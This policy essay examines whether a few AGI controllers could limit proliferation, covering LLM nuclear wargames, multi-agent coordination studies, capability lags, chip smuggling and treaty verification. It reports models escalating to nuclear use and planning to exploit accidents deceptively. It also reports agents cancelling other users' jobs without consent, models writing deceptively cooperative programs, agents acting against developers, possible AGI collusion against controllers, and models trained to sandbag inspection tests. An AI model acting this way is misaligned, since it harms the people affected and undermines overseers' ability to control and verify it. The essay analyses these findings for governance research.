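The controllers of AGIs would presumably ask their systems for advice, and might let the systems make some decisions in a fast-moving crisis. Researchers have been testing how language models handle simulated crises since at least 2024. Two studies that year tested models that are now long obsolete. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

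In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes a longer test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players stated what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had stated. They learned of each other's choices only afterwards. The options ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war.

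In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was the 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. When one player took any nuclear step, even a show of force, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The options included eight kinds of concession, but no model chose one, even when losing.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
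|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The game's rules explain a good part of these alarming numbers. Each turn, the player who escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could see from earlier turns how the territory had moved. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so neither player gained anything if both held back. Conceding could hardly ever help a player, which makes the models' refusal to do so less puzzling than Payne finds it.

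Retaliation also mattered little in the game. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A player who struck hard while its opponent was doing something milder could win outright, and two games ended this way on the last turn before a deadline. Payne's game is therefore a poor model of today's nuclear standoff, where the victim would retaliate from its submarines. It is closer to Tan's world, in which the loser cannot retaliate. Given something like those incentives, three AI models did what the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show whether real AGI controllers would face such incentives.

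The effect of deadlines seems more informative, because the rules for gaining territory were the same with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were badly surprised. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed, but the pattern fits the many-round model of Abraham and colleagues, in which restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It also suggests that testing an AGI in calm conditions may not show how it will behave in a race.

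Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the player whose action was replaced would learn that this was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent believe they were reckless. The accident rate is made up, but an AGI controller whose system attacked by mistake would also have no easy way to prove that it was a mistake.

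Payne's results also raise a doubt about intent alignment. He gave the models identical descriptions of the leaders and states they were playing, and the models took turns on both sides, but they behaved very differently. Claude escalated steadily but always stopped short of all-out war, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 was passive until it ran out of time. If each model had simply done what its leader would want, the three should have played the same leader in much the same way. This is weak evidence, because a short character sketch gives a model much less guidance than a real controller giving orders. Still, it suggests that even obedient AGIs might fill the gaps in their instructions with habits of their own, and that a controller might discover those habits only in a crisis.

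Newer models have since replaced all three, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Each game also had only two players. An experiment in which several models played at once and could gain from peace would give better evidence about whether a handful of AGIs could coexist.

### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests AI agents in much milder conflicts, where people want different things but share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares one agent that serves several people with a team in which each person has a separate agent. The paper uses 77 scenarios in four settings, and its experiments use up to five models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

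The single agent, which the researchers call a coordinator, produced better results for the group in every setting. The table gives results for two of the models, with teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

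| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging software fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and one member of each group made a particular request, sometimes for a medical reason. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

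The coordinator was instructed to serve everybody, whereas the last remaining AGI project would serve its controller, so this result does not support having only one AGI. A coordinator working for one patient would presumably have booked that patient and ignored the rest. The comparison is closer to several obedient AGIs versus a single value-aligned one, which Herd already prefers.

The ways the teams failed are more useful. Most of the trouble came from passivity and confusion, with little open hostility. When the number of people sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. If AGI controllers behaved like this, newcomers might go unpoliced because each controller left the job to the others.

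Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better results for the group as a whole, though the people whose jobs were cancelled may have objected. In the group orders, more than half of the teams running on Claude models made at least one unfounded claim about a person.

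*Worse Together* also gives some evidence on the communication and agreements that Herd relies on. Messages helped a lot in the computing budget task, where Opus 5 teams without them achieved only 7 per cent of the best result. In the clinic, where the agents could already read shared notes, most models did as well or better without messages. Agreed rules helped more reliably. Clear instructions about priorities and following through raised the Opus 5 teams' success in the clinic from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the coordinator's. In the software fixes task, teams that knew the order of priority and had a leader who dropped the last item reached 97 per cent.

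Written rules were not always enough. In the group orders, telling agents not to override each other or check out early improved the results, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. A technical block worked better. The researchers took runs in which an Opus 5 team had ignored the request and repeated them with software that prevented an agent from paying until it had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of the runs, compared with 46 per cent when they repeated the runs unchanged.

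These users all shared a platform whose owner could impose such a block. Rival governments have no such owner above them, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team leader may not be available when groups of agents form on their own. The users in these tests also had little to gain by ruining each other. The results therefore probably understate the risk of conflict between AGI controllers, but they may also understate the potential for coordination, since controllers would have much more reason than a lunch group to agree on rules in advance.

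In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against their developers' wishes, sometimes with serious consequences. These incidents suggest that controllers do not yet reliably control even today's systems. If an AGI attacked someone without orders, the victim could not easily tell whether a rival controller had ordered the attack.

### Programs that can read each other

AGIs might also be able to make agreements that people cannot, by binding themselves never to break them. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how something like this could work, at least for simple programs. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs an action. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium.

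In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in Herd's argument, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ordinary self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If either player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. They need no court, second round or trust to reach this result.

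Reading each other's code lets programs cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium, including the one in which both programs always defect. The matching rule is also fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect.

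Researchers later designed more robust programs. In 2014 Yudkowsky and several colleagues analysed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two such programs will both find the proof, rather than wait for each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a simpler method, in which a program usually simulates how the other would treat it and does the same, but in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent, cooperates without running the simulation, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. Two of them always cooperate, while a program that always defects gets an average of only 1.2 against one of them (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1).

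Language models can already take part in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that could read one another's code. Some cooperated, but others were deceptive. So a player who can read a rival's code still has to understand it, and a program can be written to look more cooperative than it is.

AGIs would be much harder to understand than the programs in these examples, which are a few lines long. An AGI would probably consist of an enormous number of trained parameters, and nobody can yet reliably predict from such parameters how a system will act in a new situation. Handing over the parameters for inspection would also give the rival a working copy of the AGI. Two controllers might avoid both problems by jointly writing a small program that could, for example, shut down both sides' data centres if either broke the agreement. Both could check every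 line, but each would still have to be sure that the other could not disconnect the program.

An intent-aligned AGI, which does whatever its controller wants, will abandon an agreement when told to, so the commitment problem remains unless the controller gives up the power to override the agreement. AGIs that could make binding agreements with each other might also agree to act against their controllers.

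Understanding a program is of little use unless it is the one actually running. A controller could show inspectors one program and run another, or keep the agreement openly with one AGI while a second prepared an attack in a hidden data centre. In the example, suppose that a player who is betrayed loses 100 instead of getting nothing. Joining the agreement then yields 3 if the rival is honest and −100 if it has a hidden copy, while staying out yields 1. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden copy is below about 2 per cent, which inspectors cannot establish by reading the visible program.

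## Measurements of how fast AI capability spreads

An agreement among AGI controllers, whether people or programs keep it, binds only those who join it. How long a small group of controllers could stay small therefore depends partly on how many others could get an AGI. Nobody has built an AGI yet, but researchers have measured how quickly today's AI capabilities spread from the leading developers to others.

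### Who is near the frontier

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four other American companies, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build their own models. Gul names fifteen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan, and thinks there are dozens.

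Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

At least 22 companies might one day build an AGI, but only two governments have authority over them. Other countries have developers, such as Mistral in France, but none has ever led the index. Having only two governments involved helps the version of Herd's plan in which the United States and China act together, because at first they would mostly have to restrain companies on their own territory. A limit drawn around today's three leaders would leave out every Chinese company.

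Many of the companies that trail the leaders publish their models' weights, which makes the models easy for outsiders to test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the score of each major open-weight model and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. The table gives some of the newest results, all for open-weight models.

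| Model | Country | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | China | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | United States | 6 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, cyber skills only, October 2026 | China | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | China | about 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | China | about 8 months | CAISI |

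These lags depend a good deal on the test and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a month had passed. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks. But in a long simulated attack on a company's network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier.

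It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI measured an average open-weight lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The four-month figure is on the low side, because an open model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. A stricter rule gives six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates the frontier has gained since late 2024. In hacking, however, AISI found that the lag shrank from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. On nearly all these measures, followers have stayed within a year of the leaders, even as the leaders improved quickly.

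### Weights that nobody can recall

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because people who have the weights can often undo it. If 10,000 people downloaded an AGI and governments deleted 99.9 per cent of the copies, the owners of the remaining ten could make more.

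Running the model is harder than storing it. A terabyte of weights would need at least thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and an AGI doing the work of thousands of people would need many more. Someone who downloaded an AGI could therefore do much less with it than a company with its own data centres. That advantage may not last, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. Someone with few chips could still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

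If even one developer publishes an AGI's weights, everyone can get them. If ten developers could each build an AGI and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one did would be 89 per cent. With two developers, it would be 36 per cent. So every project that a limit allows to continue could create newcomers, unless its members agree not to publish.

### What cheaper training does

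Newcomers could also train an AGI themselves once that becomes cheap enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model. Large investors benefit from this too, so they usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

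AGI is a fixed level of ability, so the access effect determines how many people can eventually build it. The performance effect determines how much stronger those who first controlled it will be by then. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to build defences against weaker ones before dangerous capabilities spread, but warn that this may fail in fields that favour attackers, such as biotechnology.

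They also point out that leaders lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. If AGI controllers agreed to stop improving their systems, they would create an artificial ceiling. The agreement might keep the peace among them, but newcomers would gradually catch up.

Training gets cheaper because chips improve and because better algorithms need fewer calculations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also reaches 60 as a weighted average, but its median is 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds values from 2 to 400, with a median of about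 10, using a method that its researchers call quite unreliable.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. It would take less time if chips also got cheaper.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in cost, including cheaper chips | Time for $1 billion to become $10 million |
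|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 3.1 years |
| 6 times | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 90 times | 1.0 year |

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models include some large falls in the computing used to reach a similar score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scores 150 on the index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. It used about an eleventh of the computing, although the estimate of GPT-5's computing is speculative.

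Small projects may benefit less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 may have come from two innovations that help mainly at large scale. If so, a project with $10 million would gain less from new algorithms than one with $1 billion. The fastest estimates probably also count some imitation as efficiency, because a developer can save a lot of computing by training on a stronger model's answers. But if costs keep falling at any of these rates, a small company will eventually be able to afford an AGI. *The Closing Window* notes that controls on computing would probably fail completely if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

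### Imitation, theft, hiring and smuggling

In imitation, or "distillation", a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, but it probably works best on tasks that the imitator thinks to ask about and the stronger model will perform. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so an AGI that its controller never rented out would be much harder to imitate.

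Nobody has a reliable count of stolen weights either, because a successful thief would keep quiet. Theft would eliminate the lag immediately, but only for the stolen version. A thief with few chips and researchers would soon fall behind again, though it would still have an AGI.

Methods are hard to keep secret because employees who know them can leave and use them elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of the three leading AI developers. The founders also needed a great deal of money, so hiring alone is not enough to create a frontier project.

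Chip smuggling is the best-measured of these routes, though the estimates are still very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Trade statistics give further evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

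On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes him as saying "Regretfully, I do believe" that it happens. Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and blamed a supply chain that passes the chips to "our customers' customers' customer".

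The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes how hard it was for Nvidia to check for smuggling. Its chips usually reach data centres inside computers that may stay in their boxes for weeks or months. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Nvidia's top lawyer put it on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

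Huang's testimony confirms that chips are smuggled but doesn't show whether the number smuggled is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million. Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips at all. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that these developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

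Even the lowest estimate would be enough chips for many projects like today's. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, about 5,600 H100s could complete a training run as large as Kimi K2.5's in a month. That number is under 2 per cent of the lowest estimate, although developers also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model.

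### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Chip smuggling is small compared with the legal trade. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about three times the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including China's own chips. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

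China can't easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. But Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter. LongCat shows that a latecomer can build a useful model without Nvidia chips, though its popularity on OpenRouter may owe as much to price as to ability.

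Working at the frontier of AI is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an amount very few organisations could match, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A large advantage in money gives the leader only a small advantage in time. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the yearly gains from better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing. If ability depended only on effective computing, and a follower's budget grew as fast as the leader's, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be one year behind, and one with a hundredth would be two years behind. China has about a seventh as much AI computing as the United States, so by this calculation it would be about ten months behind, but it has averaged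 seven. The comparison is rough because the two countries divide their computing among companies differently. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers get some help from imitation and published research, or that algorithms are improving more than threefold a year.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and Raschka makes the same point about the dates in his comparison. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, a competitor three months behind the public model is seven months behind the internal one. This would give the leader more time to prepare, but it would not prevent others from reaching the same level later.

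### How long a limit might last

If AGI spread at the same rate as today's models, an attempt to limit it to the three leading American companies would probably fail within about a year without new controls. The lags between publicly released models are mostly three to ten months, and counting unreleased models might add a few more. A short lag would help protect a second project from the first, as in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, but the conditions that keep the lag short would also let fourth and fifth projects catch up.

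A limit that let both the United States and China have AGI could last longer, because other countries are further behind and have few chips. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and if they did the same with AGI, the limit would fail as soon as they caught up. If nobody published or stole the weights, outsiders would have to wait for training to get cheaper. The table implies that the cost of training an AGI would fall from $1 billion to $10 million in one to three years, or about four if chips stopped improving. Falling to $10 million from $10 billion would take 50% longer. Rich states and companies could afford to train one sooner. Herd's plan needs the limit to last until somebody solves value alignment, and it would be optimistic to expect that within a few years.

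These estimates assume that the last steps to AGI will spread like the earlier ones. A secret discovery might hold followers back, but the record gives little reason to expect that. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. 130 days later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached a comparable score by Raschka's measure.

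Recursive self-improvement could make the same lag matter much more, perhaps enough to let the leading project shut down those behind it. Measurements of today's models cannot show whether that would happen, because people still do part of the work of improving them.

The measured lags also come from a period when the leaders sold access to powerful models to over a billion people, published some of their research and let employees leave for competitors. A company that had an AGI might stop doing all of this, or its government might make it stop. Followers would then lose much of the help they get today, but they would have far more reason to try to steal the weights.

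## What inspectors would need for a limit and for a halt

No government is likely to restrain its AGI project just because a rival says it has done the same. Somebody has to check, and the work this requires depends on what the governments have agreed.

A moratorium sets one ceiling on AI training for everybody, so inspectors have to find any training run above it, wherever it takes place. A halt of all other projects works the same way, except that one project may exceed the ceiling. A limit on proliferation allows several projects to exceed it, so inspectors also have to count those projects, compare their strength, and make sure that none is secretly racing ahead.

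### Four scenarios and their conditions

Barnett and Scher sort about 400 research questions into four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. Each scenario works only under certain conditions.

| Scenario | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Halt | Governments can detect and stop dangerous AI work in every country, and can keep this up for years or decades |
| US National Project | The United States keeps its lead, prevents theft, war and a power grab at home, aligns its AI, and turns its lead into dominance |
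| Light-Touch | Governments leave AI companies mostly alone, and defences keep up with people who misuse powerful models |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers can see each other's projects and disrupt them before any of them wins |

Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch would last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters militarily. They rate it high-risk for misuse and loss of control, and rate Threat of Sabotage high-risk for war. Their plan starts with an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop AI development if governments ever decide to. A halt could then begin with an emergency response, followed by a pause of months or years and then a long moratorium. If the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause alone at first and use its lead to negotiate. Otherwise, China would have to pause at the same time.

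A limit on proliferation is not one of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios. It would need most of the monitoring that a halt needs, and its members would have to see into each other's projects at least as well as under Threat of Sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask how far AI could spread before an Off Switch stopped being feasible, but they leave the question open. The answer matters for Herd's plan because a moratorium is the obvious fallback if a limit starts to fail, and by then it might be too late for one.

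### The draft agreement

Six months later, MIRI published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The text measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
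| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

This ceiling is strict. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much computing as the ceiling allows, and training GPT-5 took about 66 times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

The treaty also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments register the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards.

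The most unusual part of the treaty restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. MIRI's researchers think this is enforceable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total. Governments would interview such people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad.

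Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, which the other members promise not to treat as aggression. A state may leave after a year's notice, but it must first hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters. A nuclear power that wanted to build superintelligence seems very unlikely to do that.

A serious weakness in the rules on surprise inspections is that the executive council has to approve each one by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other could still use force if it had credible evidence of a violation, and would probably treat the veto as further evidence. A dispute over one building could then go straight from a refused inspection to sabotage, much as it could under MAIM.

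### A thousand chips for a month

Suppose somebody wants to exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations with 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so the run reaches the ceiling in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

That site is small, with chips amounting to less than half a per cent of the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well outsiders could spot sites of different sizes. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need.

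| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Power | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of its size |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |

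Satellite images work well for finding data centres above 10 megawatts. In one test, software that searched them found every such site in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much in finding a one-megawatt site either, because somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres use at least that much power, and so do many factories and hospitals.

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out even a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for, enough for a thousand sites like the one in the example. They rely on public research, so intelligence agencies may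 well do better.

Surprise inspections would close this gap only with good intelligence. The draft agreement allows at most 20 a year in any one country. If a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold such a site, 20 random inspections have a 2 per cent chance of finding the one that does. If spies or whistleblowers can narrow the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Inspectors also have to find the chips before anybody starts the run, because the host has 24 hours to let them in and the largest sites could finish the run in seven hours.

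A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. The 1,000-chip site would need 79 years to reach that limit, and 100,000 chips would need 289 days, so cheating would require a large site and a long training run. But that ceiling would permit models trained with 15 times as much computing as GPT-5, and nobody knows whether those would be safe. MIRI's researchers chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

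### Checking the projects that continue

Small secret sites matter less to the balance between projects permitted under a limit than they do to a moratorium. Suppose two permitted projects have a million chips each and one hides another 100,000. The extra 10 per cent of computing is worth about a month's progress if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers assume. Under the moratorium, 1,000 hidden chips could match the largest legal training run in a month and reach twelve times its size in a year.

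A limit becomes difficult to verify at the permitted sites. Inspectors can count the chips there, but a secret algorithm three times as efficient would put one project a year ahead of the other without extra chips. Inspectors could also test the finished models, but a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, and there is no reliable way yet to rule that out.

Inspectors would also have to know what each AGI was doing. MIRI's researchers think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research. An early moratorium would mostly avoid this problem. Today's methods need faster connections between chips for training than for running a finished model, so inspectors could require slow connections. A limit on AGIs can't avoid the problem, because the members already have systems that can do the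 research. There may also be less time for an early moratorium than MIRI's researchers thought. They wrote that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up progress toward superintelligence much, but by October 2026 coding agents were already crucial to AI engineering.

A limit also gives inspectors less warning than a halt. A state that expels them from a million-chip project could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days, using staff and software already in place. The draft moratorium has a milder version of this problem, because it lets states keep their chips. Its drafters considered destroying the chips, which might give the rest of the world a decade to react, but decided the benefits of using them were worth the risk.

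A moratorium is easier to verify at the sites inspectors know about, but a limit depends less on finding every small site they don't know about. Known sites seem to be the bigger problem for a limit, because a powerful AGI used for secret research at one of them could upset the balance within months.

A limit would probably be easier to agree on, at least for the United States and China, because both would keep their projects. A moratorium would treat everyone alike, but the United States would lose its lead, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge. A halt of all other projects would be hardest for the rivals to accept, because they would have to stop while the leader continued. They would surely want their own inspectors inside the remaining project, but its owner would have little reason to admit them once it was far ahead.

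States will keep a signed agreement only if they expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two states that can preserve the present balance of power or restart the race. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that a state that breaks the agreement first wins 75 per cent of the races that don't end in catastrophe. Breaking it is then worth 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe, but less than 1 if the risk is above 11 per cent. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to be above 56 per cent for both states to keep the agreement. Controllers with perfectly obedient AGIs have less to fear from a race than Aarne and Petrie assume, so they would need stronger reasons to keep the agreement, such as fear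 of war.

### Chips with built-in checks

Permanent inspectors inside a rival's best AI laboratory would learn many of the rival's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could do part of the inspectors' job while revealing less.

Each AI chip would be in a sealed enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", which would handle all the data and instructions that go in or out of the chip. This processor could record what the chip does and sign statements about it with a secret key. By combining the statements from thousands of chips, a state could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without disclosing the exact number, the code or the data. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the key and could also ruin the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

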